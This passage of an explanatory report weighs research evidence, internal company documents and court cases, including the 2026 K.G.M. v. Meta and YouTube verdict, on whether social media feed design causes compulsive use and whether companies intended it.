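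The third step comes from Skinner's research. Eyal illustrates the loop with successful products, but this is weak evidence that the loop made them successful, since unsuccessful apps also had notifications and unpredictable feeds. He also sensibly asks makers whether they would use the product themselves and whether it improves users' lives, though a designer can answer yes to both and still be wrong about how it affects them. The books show that designers could learn these techniques openly, but determining whether a particular company used them to produce compulsive use requires that company's records.

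### How the ranking works

To get a video's score, the recommender system multiplies each of its predictions by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight on viewing × predicted seconds) + (weight on likes × chance of a like) + (weight on shares × chance of a share)

In this invented example, only the weight on viewing time changes. A like predicted with certainty would add 10 points to a post's score, and a share predicted with certainty would add 40. Real systems use many more predictions.

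| Video | Predicted viewing | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Score at 0.1 points per second | Score at 0.2 points per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair lesson | 15 seconds | 20% | 5% | 1.5 + 2 + 2 = **5.5** | 3 + 2 + 2 = **7.0** |
| Car crash compilation | 40 seconds | 5% | 1% | 4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = **4.9** | 8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = **8.9** |

The repair lesson ranks first at the lower weight and the car crashes rank first at the higher one, with the order switching at about 0.12 points per second. Only the company's choice of weight differs between the two cases, since the user's tastes and the software's predictions stay the same. If managers run A/B tests and keep whichever weights raise viewing time, the feed can drift towards putting car crashes first without anyone deciding that people should see more of them.

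Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and Instagram and Twitter moved from chronological to ranked feeds ten years later. Companies still gain from better ranking. NDTV's *AI-Driven Algorithm Increases Screen Time Of Facebook, Instagram Users* reports that in 2024 Meta attributed an 8% increase in time spent on Facebook and a 6% increase on Instagram to improved recommendations. For someone who spent 40 minutes a day on Facebook, an 8% increase is about three more minutes a day.

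Single improvements usually add much less. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that about two months of work on Netflix's recommender raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%, which is less than half a day a year for someone who watched on 200 days. The paper also cites an estimate that returning to the main method of ten years earlier would reduce viewing days by 4%. Even this ten-year gain is modest compared with the effect on minutes that the much smaller autoplay trial found. The two measures differ, though, since better recommendations could lengthen an evening's viewing without adding a day.

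A company can also raise the scores of particular videos, which may have unintended effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which a short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The platform boosted the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. For someone who spent 20 minutes on the app in those hours, the rise would be about three minutes a night.

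The recommender learns from a reminder to stop as it does from any other video in the feed. The researchers believe that the clips revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated. After users watched them, the system showed more celebrity videos of other kinds. The random assignment shows that the campaign increased use, but the evidence for the explanation is less direct, such as changes in what people saw afterwards.

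### Trials that replace the ranked feed

The best-known test is *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to give a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. People who kept Facebook's ranked feed spent 73% more time there than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed reduced time spent by about a fifth on Facebook and about a tenth on Instagram.

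*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested a more drastic change on an Indian app similar to TikTok. The app replaced its personalised feed with random posts for two million randomly chosen users, while six million others kept the usual feed. Average time on the app fell by 35% over a month, which came to about five minutes a day among active users of Hindi content. The number of posts viewed fell by only 14%. Some of the time probably moved to other platforms, where the users most affected by the change reported spending more time. A trial on one app can therefore overstate how much total screen time would fall.

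Kalra's result also fits poorly with the slot-machine comparison. Showing posts at random should make it harder to predict when the next good one will come, yet people used the app less. Presumably they saw fewer posts they liked, and the unpredictability did not make up for that.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, including people who started on each type. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Engagement rose among people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one. Because this trial also added ranking to feeds that lacked it, irritation at losing a familiar feed probably doesn't fully explain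 the fall in use in the other two trials.

Some changes to a feed's ranking affect how users feel without changing how long they stay. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and those who saw more felt angrier and sadder, but neither group's time on X changed significantly. A court asking whether ranking prolongs use should therefore check which part of the ranking an experiment changed.

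### When a feature is just convenient

Companies can fairly reply that people use a product more when it gets better. Replacing a feed with random posts makes it worse for almost everyone, so the 35% in Kalra's study includes time that people were glad to spend. The 21 minutes from the autoplay trial may also include such time, since some viewers like the next episode to start on its own.

Researchers would distinguish features that users value from those that exploit them by letting people try a product with and without a feature and telling them how it changed their use. People would then choose whether to keep it, with both options equally easy to select. They value the feature if they keep it and later think the extra time was well spent. It exploits them if it makes them use the product for longer than they planned and they would turn it off, but it stays on because it is the default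 or the setting is hard to find. The result can differ from one user to another.

The autoplay trial came close to this test. After trying Netflix without autoplay, about half of the participants planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to keep it off, and 13% were undecided. Some of those who wanted it back liked the convenience, and others preferred to put things back as they were. One participant who found the change useful said she had become more aware of how many episodes she was watching. But the researchers had not told anyone about the 21 minutes before asking, and some people might have chosen differently if they had known.

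Netflix also made autoplay harder to turn off than it needed to be. At the time of the study, people could turn it off only in a web browser, although 92% of the participants usually watched on a television. Before the trial, all the participants had autoplay on, and 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, yet 62% disagreed with a statement about liking content to play automatically. *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* (Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 regular users, who also described features that encouraged them to watch more than they had planned. Autoplay may be a default that viewers like these would not have chosen.

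Notifications also vary in value. A person may want to know about a message from her sister but have no use for a reminder that she hasn't opened the app in days. The Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications* randomly assigned 420 people to enable or disable alerts from a news app and found some benefits from having them on. But Facebook's year-long experiment suggests that users were happier with far fewer notifications than the company had been sending.

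Researchers can evaluate ranking by comparing what it selects with what people say they value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports a study in which Twitter users rated posts from the platform's engagement-based ranking and from a chronological feed. Users valued the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

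## Measuring how much use people would rather not have

Economists have a test that doesn't require diagnosing anyone. They ask whether people use a product more than they want to, and whether using it today makes them use it more tomorrow. They call the first a self-control problem and the second habit formation. A smoker who resolves every evening to quit but smokes again the next morning has both. Habit formation alone can be harmless, since someone who practises the piano daily finds it easier to sit down and play the next day.

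In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured both in a randomised trial. They recruited American adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram in spring 2020 and analysed data from 1,933 people. Software on each person's Android phone recorded which app was on screen every five seconds. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. The average participant spent 153 minutes a day on the tracked apps. The researchers call all of this social media, although people also use browsers for banking and news.

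### Paying people to cut down, and letting them set limits

To test for habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. They may have cut back only for the money, so this doesn't show that the 56 minutes were unwanted. But after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Without habit formation, their use should have returned to normal at once.

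To test for self-control problems, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app. Depending on the version, people who reached a limit could override it immediately, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 89% set at least one tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Access to the limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

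Someone who can stop when she intends to has little reason to want a limit, but participants were willing, on average, to give up $4.20 to keep theirs for three weeks. People in the control group also underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them how much they had been using the apps.

People with limits spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps, about half the time they had cut. In the payment group, well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people reported better concentration and less distraction. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

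### How 22 minutes a day becomes 31% of use

The limits trial lasted only 12 weeks, so Allcott and colleagues used a model to estimate what self-control problems add in the long run. It treats past use as a stock of habit that fades over time but raises current use. Written in minutes a day, with each period lasting three weeks, the main version is:

use now = *a* + *λ* × habit stock + *T*

next period's habit stock = *ρ* × (habit stock now + use now)

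Here *a* is how much a person would use without habit or temptation, and *T* is the extra use that comes directly from temptation, which she would not have chosen in advance. The number *λ* (lambda) measures how strongly habit raises use, and *ρ* (rho) is the share of the stock that carries over to the next period.

The estimates of *λ* and *ρ* come from the payment trial. People who had cut their use by 56 minutes were still using the apps 19 minutes less in the next period, so each minute of use in one period adds about 19/56, or 0.34 minutes, to the next. The reduction then shrank from 19 to 12 minutes, which implies that *ρ* is about 0.3 and *λ* about 1.15. For *T*, the researchers used the limits trial and assumed that limits remove temptation completely, so *T* is the 24.3 minutes by which limits reduced use in the first three weeks.

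When use is steady from one period to the next, the habit stock equals *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times use. Habit then accounts for 1.15 × 0.3/0.7, or about 49%, of use, and *a* and *T* make up the other 51%. Removing temptation therefore lowers use by 24.3/0.51, or about 48 minutes a day. About half of this is the direct effect of temptation, and the rest is the habit it builds up.

Without self-control problems, someone who uses the apps for 153 minutes a day would use them for about 105 minutes. The 48-minute difference is 31% of her use, and adds up to more than five and a half hours a week. But few people are close to the average. According to a follow-up brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. So a court could not assume that 31% of a particular plaintiff's use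 was unwanted.

The 16% reduction comes directly from the trial, whereas the 31% depends on the model. Under the model, the effect of limits should grow over time as habits fade, but in the trial it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. People may have become less motivated to keep to the limits. On the other hand, many participants could override their limits, so the trial may have underestimated temptation. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave figures higher than 31%.

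### Staying because everyone else does

People may also use a product because their friends do, even though they wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with more than 1,000 US college students in 2023. They asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer would then draw an offer, and a student selected for the study would be offered that amount to deactivate if it was at least what she had asked for. Asking for more than she needed would not raise the payment and could make her miss an offer she would have accepted.

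The researchers then described a larger study in which other students at the same university would also receive offers to quit. Finally, they asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students to quit together. The table shows users' average answers.

| Who quits for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
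| The student, when the others also have offers to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to go without TikTok for a month if no one else did, but would pay $24 to go without it if everyone else did too. The $55 in the first row overstates how much better off TikTok makes its users, because it includes the cost to a student of being left out when she quits alone. That cost is the sum of the two amounts, $79. For Instagram it is $53.

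Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit, but only 46% of Instagram users would, and the median Instagram user would need to be paid $10 to accept that. Yet when the researchers simply asked students whether they would prefer a world without the platform, more Instagram users (57%) than TikTok users (33%) said yes. Some students may want TikTok off their campus for a month without wanting to abolish it, but the reversal is still a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact dollar figures.

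The mass deactivation also never happened, because the researchers could not recruit the required two thirds of students at any university. In the Instagram study, participants had put the chance of this happening at 45% on average, so many had some reason to answer carefully. As a check, the researchers asked other students the same questions about map apps. On average, those students still wanted to keep the apps, so the questions alone do not make people reject a product.

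Some people use a platform they want everyone to quit. When asked why, 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users mainly cited the fear of missing out, and fewer cited addiction, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). Research from UNSW Business School likewise suggests that platforms can keep users without addicting them, because being off the network is worse than being on it (Donaldson, 2026, *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*).

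A student in this trap may have no self-control problem. She might open Instagram as often as she plans to, given that her friends are there. A time limit would not solve her problem, though it could help someone who keeps scrolling past midnight. The trap therefore should not be added to the 31%, and it would not by itself be evidence that her use is compulsive.

### What happens when people stop

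If social media worked like an addictive drug, people who gave it up would crave it and feel worse for days. Stieger and Lewetz (2018), in *A Week Without Using Social Media*, found some signs of this. During a week off, participants reported more craving and boredom, and felt social pressure to return. Of the 152 participants, 90 lapsed, on average less than twice and for about three minutes (*Taking just one week off from social media causes withdrawal symptoms*). The researchers found no substantial rebound in use afterwards.

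Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, asked 51 British students to stay off social media for a week and did not find that their craving increased. Only seven managed it completely, but average use fell from 208 minutes a day to 35. The researchers also tested desire indirectly by letting students press a key rapidly to earn time on social media. Students did not press more after the week than before it. Those with more symptoms of problematic use did not show a greater increase in craving either.

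The study had no control group, and 35 minutes a day may have been enough to prevent craving. None of the students had sought clinical help for their social media use, as Nautilus' *Social media is not heroin* points out. Withdrawal therefore seems mild or absent in ordinary users. The small group of patients whom clinicians describe as unable to stop might react differently, and these studies provide little evidence about them.

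In *Taking a break from your smartphone changes your brain, study finds*, Dolan (2025) reports that restricting phone use for 72 hours altered activity in brain regions linked to reward and self-control. Many changes in routine could affect these regions, so a lawyer would need evidence of symptoms as well as brain scans to argue that this was withdrawal.

The reasons people give for returning to social media resemble those in the collective trap study. *Social media use attitudes detox and craving in typical and frequent users* (Robertson et al., 2023), a study of 208 British users aged 18 to 28, found that people managed sustained breaks and used social media mainly for connection and information rather than because of craving.

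Abstinence studies give more support to habit formation than to withdrawal. After their week off social media, the students in Wadsley and Ihssen's study used it for 146 minutes a day, 30% less than before. Wadsley and Ihssen also cite an earlier trial in which people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks used it less afterwards.

*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports an experiment with 269 Danish teenagers aged 13 to 17, which suggests that much everyday use is automatic. Researchers logged the teenagers' phone use for two weeks, then randomly assigned them to one of three interruptions when they tried to open a social media app. Asking them to plan their use reduced it by 34% from its earlier level, and a brief wait reduced it by 38%. Asking them to reflect made no clear difference, so a general decline in use probably does not explain the other results. The teenagers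 often gave up before the app opened, and their well-being did not fall. However, a delay can deter people from use they want, so the 38% does not measure unwanted use.

### Volunteers, stated wishes and snacks

People who join these studies may be unusual. About 3.3 million people saw the ads for the Digital Addiction study and 26,101 clicked on them. The ads did not mention phones or social media, which should have made the study less attractive to people especially worried about their use. When Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to match the age, sex, education and other characteristics of US adults, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose. But weighting cannot correct for differences the researchers did not measure, such as how much people care about their screen time.

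Selection was a more obvious problem in the collective trap study, where only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% would have preferred a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* has an even weaker design for measuring the effect of a break, because after two weeks of monitoring, participants chose whether to take a week off. Those who chose the break may have been the most likely to benefit.

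Participants may also say they want to cut down because it sounds responsible. The Digital Addiction surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their stated ideal. Few would probably have done so unprompted, since only 5% of those who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use. But politeness towards researchers is a poor explanation for why the limits still reduced use nine weeks after the last survey that guided people through setting them. The payments and the limits also improved survey measures of addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who had said at the start that they wanted to restrict their use.

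A change of mind can look like a failure of self-control. In *I can never be in a room alone*, a study based on student focus groups, some students described deleting apps before exams and reinstalling them later. The researchers treat this as relapse, but a student who reinstalls Instagram after her last exam may have planned to do so. Another student hid their phone in a kitchen drawer to study and soon ran downstairs to check it, which is much better evidence of a self-control problem.

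Self-control problems are also common with products and activities that have no feed. In the Digital Addiction survey, social media and smartphones were among the five activities that people most often thought they did too much or too little, along with exercise, healthy eating and saving for retirement. Some people also watch more television or eat more snacks than they intend. An estimate of unwanted social media use can therefore be correct without showing that the platforms' design is unusual.

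The trials changed people's incentives and gave them limits but left the apps as they were, so they cannot show how much of the 48 minutes comes from autoplay, the ranking of posts or having friends online. They also cannot show what a company's managers knew. The data are from 2020, before short video spread across the other platforms. Results were similar for participants under 30, but nobody in the study was under 18. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the difference between features that people would reject in advance and those that are merely engaging.

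A platform could test whether autoplay causes unwanted use by turning it off for a random half of its users and offering everyone the same time limits. If the group without autoplay used the app less and also wanted the limits less, autoplay would probably be a cause.

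## What company documents and court cases show about intent

Accusations against social media companies often combine three claims: that the company aimed to increase use, that it knew some of the use was compulsive, and that it intended compulsive use.

Suppose an app's managers keep a midnight notification because it raises use by 5%. A researcher then tells them that many of the teenagers who respond to it are trying to stop using the app at night, so the managers now know that some of the extra use is compulsive. They intend that compulsion only if they keep the notification because those teenagers can't resist it. If they keep it for its effect on other users and accept what it does to the teenagers, they are disregarding a known harm rather than aiming at it, though a court can still punish them for that.

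### Where the quotations come from

Most of the famous quotations come from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a 235-page brief that lawyers for six school districts filed against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google in a federal court in California. The companies had asked the judge to rule for them without a trial. To prevent that, the districts only had to show that a reasonable jury could side with them, and the judge had to draw reasonable inferences in the districts’ favour. The districts’ lawyers had good reason to pick the most damaging lines and little reason to add context that helped the companies.

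Duffy (2025) noted in *Lawsuit alleges social media giants buried their own research* that CNN could not verify the quotations. In January 2026 the court partly unsealed some of the exhibits, and The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, listed longer extracts in *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s "Top Priority"* (2026).

Some quotations give a different impression in the longer extracts. In a staff chat at Meta in September 2020, someone wrote "IG is a drug", meaning Instagram. The next message began with "Lol", extended the comparison to all social media, and added "We're basically pushers". The districts' brief quotes the first and last of these remarks but omits what came between them. Banter between colleagues is weak evidence of what a company planned, although people do joke about things they believe. Similarly, a 2018 Meta document says that Facebook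 use is correlated with lower well-being, but adds that the effect reverses when researchers follow people over time.

### Plans to increase use

There is plenty of evidence that the companies wanted people, especially teenagers, to use their products more. According to a Meta email from 2016, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had made teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. Slides from 2018 put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at roughly $270. At YouTube, which Google owns, an internal document set the goals of increasing the number of "habitual users" and making YouTube "a daily habit".

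These goals do not show that anyone wanted users to lose control, since publishers of newspapers and language courses also want people to come back every day. But some YouTube staff saw that the goals could conflict with users' interests. Duffy quotes them saying that driving more frequent daily use was "not well-aligned" with efforts to improve digital well-being. Google replied that the lawsuits "fundamentally misunderstand how YouTube works" and that the allegations were untrue.

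### What the companies knew about compulsive use

The companies' own research is better evidence of what they knew than the staff chat. In 2023 Meta began a study of 4,000 US teenagers. According to the school districts' brief, 37% reported low "attentiveness" on Instagram, meaning unintended, unaware or habitual use, and 28% had trouble controlling their use when they wanted to. In a Meta survey of 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries, nearly 40% of the teenagers reported low attentiveness and 20% reported trouble controlling their use. People who had this trouble reported 17% to 23% more interference with work, school or relationships.

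These figures are well above the 11% of adolescents whom the HBSC survey classified as problematic users, probably because they include milder problems. They do not show that a fifth of teenagers are addicted, but Meta still knew that many of its young users found it hard to stop.

Another internal Meta analysis found that 43% of teenagers used Instagram between midnight and 4 a.m. at least once a week. Among those whose late-night use was problematic, two thirds started a session from a notification. Some of these notifications may have been messages from friends that the teenagers wanted to read, but the finding still pointed to a feature that Meta could change.

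A 2021 TikTok strategy document calls compulsive use of the app "rampant" and says younger users have "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". Another internal report says minors lack the "executive mental function to control their screen time". The strategy document also argues that users need better tools to manage their use. It says the belief that TikTok is addictive was the biggest deterrent to using it, so such tools could have helped the company as well as its users. TikTok replied that the brief "inaccurately rewrites our history" and pointed to more than 50 preset safety, privacy and security settings for teenagers.

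Executives at Snap, which makes Snapchat, acknowledged that users with "the Snapchat addiction" had "no room for anything else". Snap replied that its app opens to the camera rather than a feed and has no public likes. That is a fair answer to complaints about feeds, but it doesn't address streaks, which Snap's own documents link to compulsive use, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*.

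In slides from 2018, YouTube staff concluded that autoplay could be disrupting sleep and that limiting it at night might help. In 2021, someone commenting on another set of slides asked how YouTube was measuring well-being and suggested that it wasn't.

Meta says that the districts relied on "cherry-picked quotes", and that for more than a decade it has researched problems and made changes to protect teenagers. This defence has some merit. A company that asks its users about compulsive use will collect embarrassing documents, so a court that counted those documents against it would favour companies that avoided finding out. It makes more sense to look at what managers did after they learned of a problem, including whether they told anyone outside the company. The districts say Meta never disclosed the results of either survey on control.

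### The study that Meta stopped

The best-known case of undisclosed research is Project Mercury. In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment with the survey company Nielsen. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while others carried on as normal. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. Meta did not run the full study or publish the pilot results.

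The company said at the time that negative news stories about Facebook had influenced participants' answers. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether it was "really possible" to claim that this explained the whole effect. A researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that if bad results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had hidden research on cigarettes.

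Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says that researchers tried to keep participants' expectations from affecting the study's results, and stopped when the pilot showed that they had failed. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that he called the methodology flawed. The problem is real, but it affects almost every study of this kind, and Meta could have published its study and explained the limitation, as researchers elsewhere have done.

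The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered no. The pilot results the plaintiffs quote concern people in general, so they do not directly contradict that answer. But Meta had records of app use and had surveyed tens of thousands of users, so it could presumably have calculated such a correlation.

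Project Mercury is evidence of what Meta knew about possible harm to mental health. It is much weaker evidence about compulsion, because people can feel better after quitting something that was easy to quit.

### The gap between knowing and intending

No manager says in these quotations that users should be unable to stop, though some of the quotations come close. A senior researcher at Instagram wrote that the product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to increase engagement, and recommended alerting people to its effects on them. Meta didn't follow the recommendation. In December 2020 a data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience wrote that some users were clearly addicted, and worried that pushing for more sessions gave Meta an incentive to make its products more addictive without making them much more valuable. Both employees were warning about the effects of the company's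 goals rather than announcing a plan to cause them.

TikTok's managers allegedly rejected a time limit that would have locked users out of the app once they reached it, because less scrolling meant "fewer ads". The existing tool let users enter a passcode and continue. If the account is accurate, managers weighed users' control against revenue and chose revenue. That supports an accusation of conscious disregard, but managers could have made that choice without wanting anyone to use TikTok compulsively.

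Plaintiffs can reasonably reply that few managers would write down such a wish, and that jurors may infer it from repeated decisions to ignore warnings. The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, has referred to "intentional design choices to foster compulsive use". However, she wrote this while deciding whether the districts' claims could proceed, a stage at which a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so it was not a finding about what the companies intended.

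### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury examined internal documents from Meta and YouTube and heard both sides explain them. The plaintiff, K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who said she had started watching YouTube at 6 and using Instagram at 9, and had become addicted. She blamed the apps for worsening her anxiety, depression and distress about her appearance. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Hers was a bellwether trial, a test case held first to indicate the likely outcome of many similar lawsuits.

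Her lawyers argued that the companies had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users of the danger. They did not blame particular posts. K.G.M. testified that infinite scroll on Instagram had harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay had contributed to her addiction, according to Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). Her mother said that she had learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter began using the apps, and would never have given her a phone had she known earlier.

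The jurors answered seven questions about Meta, which Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) sets out. In simpler words, they were:

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
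5. Did it fail to warn of the danger adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions for safe use?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to all seven questions and found YouTube negligent too. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026) reports that jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and harm, and 9 to 3 on the damages and how to divide them. California requires only nine of 12 jurors to agree in a civil case. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It added $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000.

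The companies' main defence was that something else had caused the plaintiff's problems. Meta pointed to abuse and turmoil in her family, and argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, argued that its service was neither social media nor addictive. The Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial* quotes him as saying that the infinite scrolling in this case lasted "as little as a minute and 14 seconds".

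K.G.M. could win even if jurors partly accepted these arguments. A negligent company is liable if it was a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other causes (Thomson Reuters, 2026). A juror could believe that family turmoil had done more damage than Instagram and still answer yes to the second question.

The seven questions also did not require proof of intent. A juror who thought Meta did not know Instagram was dangerous, but should have, would answer yes to the third question. To award punitive damages, however, the jury had to find that K.G.M. had proved "malice, oppression, or fraud" by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the one for negligence. On a second *Verdict Form*, the jurors answered yes for both companies.

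In California, the legal meaning of malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, not just a wish to hurt someone. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, upheld the punitive award against Meta on that basis. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement by lawyers who represent K.G.M., quotes her as finding substantial evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. The verdict therefore supports the claim that the companies knowingly accepted a danger, but it does not establish that they set out to make K.G.M. or anyone else a compulsive user.

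On 9 June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that YouTube's features could maximise engagement to the point of addiction. In such a ruling, a judge decides whether the evidence was enough for a reasonable jury, so she may uphold a verdict she would not have reached herself. *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

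Even if the verdict survives, it concerns only one person's case. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction case* (2026) describes K.G.M.'s case as one of the strongest among thousands of personal injury lawsuits. Other plaintiffs may have used the apps less, or have weaker evidence that the apps harmed them. The jury did not need to decide how many teenagers use Instagram compulsively.

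### The objection that designing a feed is publishing

The appeals are likely to depend on whether American law allows such a case at all. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online companies from liability as publishers of what other people post. The companies also rely on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform can be exercising that freedom when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The court did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

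Meta argues, roughly, that infinite scroll harms nobody by itself, since an endless feed of blank posts would soon bore everyone. It says any harm to K.G.M. came from the posts she saw, which other users had made. Deciding how to organise and present those posts is, in Meta's view, a publisher's job, so a court that penalises it for infinite scroll treats it as a publisher and forces it to change how it presents speech.

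Kuhl rejected this before the trial and again afterwards. In her 2025 ruling, she accepted that infinite scroll leads people to content, but held that a company can still be liable for harm from the feature itself. She noted that other courts had refused to grant immunity when the only reason for it was that the harm would not have happened without someone else's content. She also distinguished infinite scroll from a publisher's choice of what to include in a collection, because the alleged harm came from how users interacted with the platform, whatever they were viewing. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury received repeated instructions not to consider content.

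Section 230 still limited the case. In 2024 Kuhl ruled that some features could not be a basis for liability, and Meta could still tell the jury that content had caused K.G.M.'s injuries. In the federal cases, Gonzalez Rogers has allowed school districts to claim that the companies failed to warn about the addiction risks of any feature. That claim is easier to separate from publishing, because a company can add a warning without changing what its feed shows.

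The distinction between design and content works better for some features than for others. Autoplay starts the next video regardless of what it shows, and a streak counts days whatever friends send each other. But a recommender system works by choosing content. People in Kalra's trial used the app much less when it showed random posts, so the choice of posts accounted for much of the feed's pull. An appeal court could accept Kuhl's reasoning for autoplay and reject it for ranking.

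If the companies win on this point, a court could overturn the verdict without deciding that the jury was wrong about the facts. Regulators and parents could still learn from the trial evidence.

### New Mexico's verdict and the states' settlement

The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case that also led to a $567 million fund. The state's attorney general had accused Meta of failing to protect children from predators. The lawsuit also alleged that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. *Meta, YouTube found liable in US social media addiction case* (Janjevic, 2026) reports that Meta indicated it would appeal. This verdict adds little to the evidence on compulsive use, because a company can fail to keep predators away from children whether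 or not its feed is addictive.

In New Mexico's separate privacy case against Meta, a judge ordered the company in October 2026 to pay a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. This case did not concern addictive design, so adding the two cases together would overstate the penalties for addiction.

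The states' lawsuits over addictive design ended in a settlement. In June, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the states' claims before trial, finding that the two sides disagreed about facts that a jury should decide. The trial began in Oakland, California, in August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profits ahead of safety and focused on how long and how often people used its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend its record when the parties announced the settlement on 26 August.

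Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta also accepted time limits and other product changes for teenagers, but it did not admit wrongdoing. The federal part of the settlement still needed Judge Gonzalez Rogers's approval when the parties announced it.

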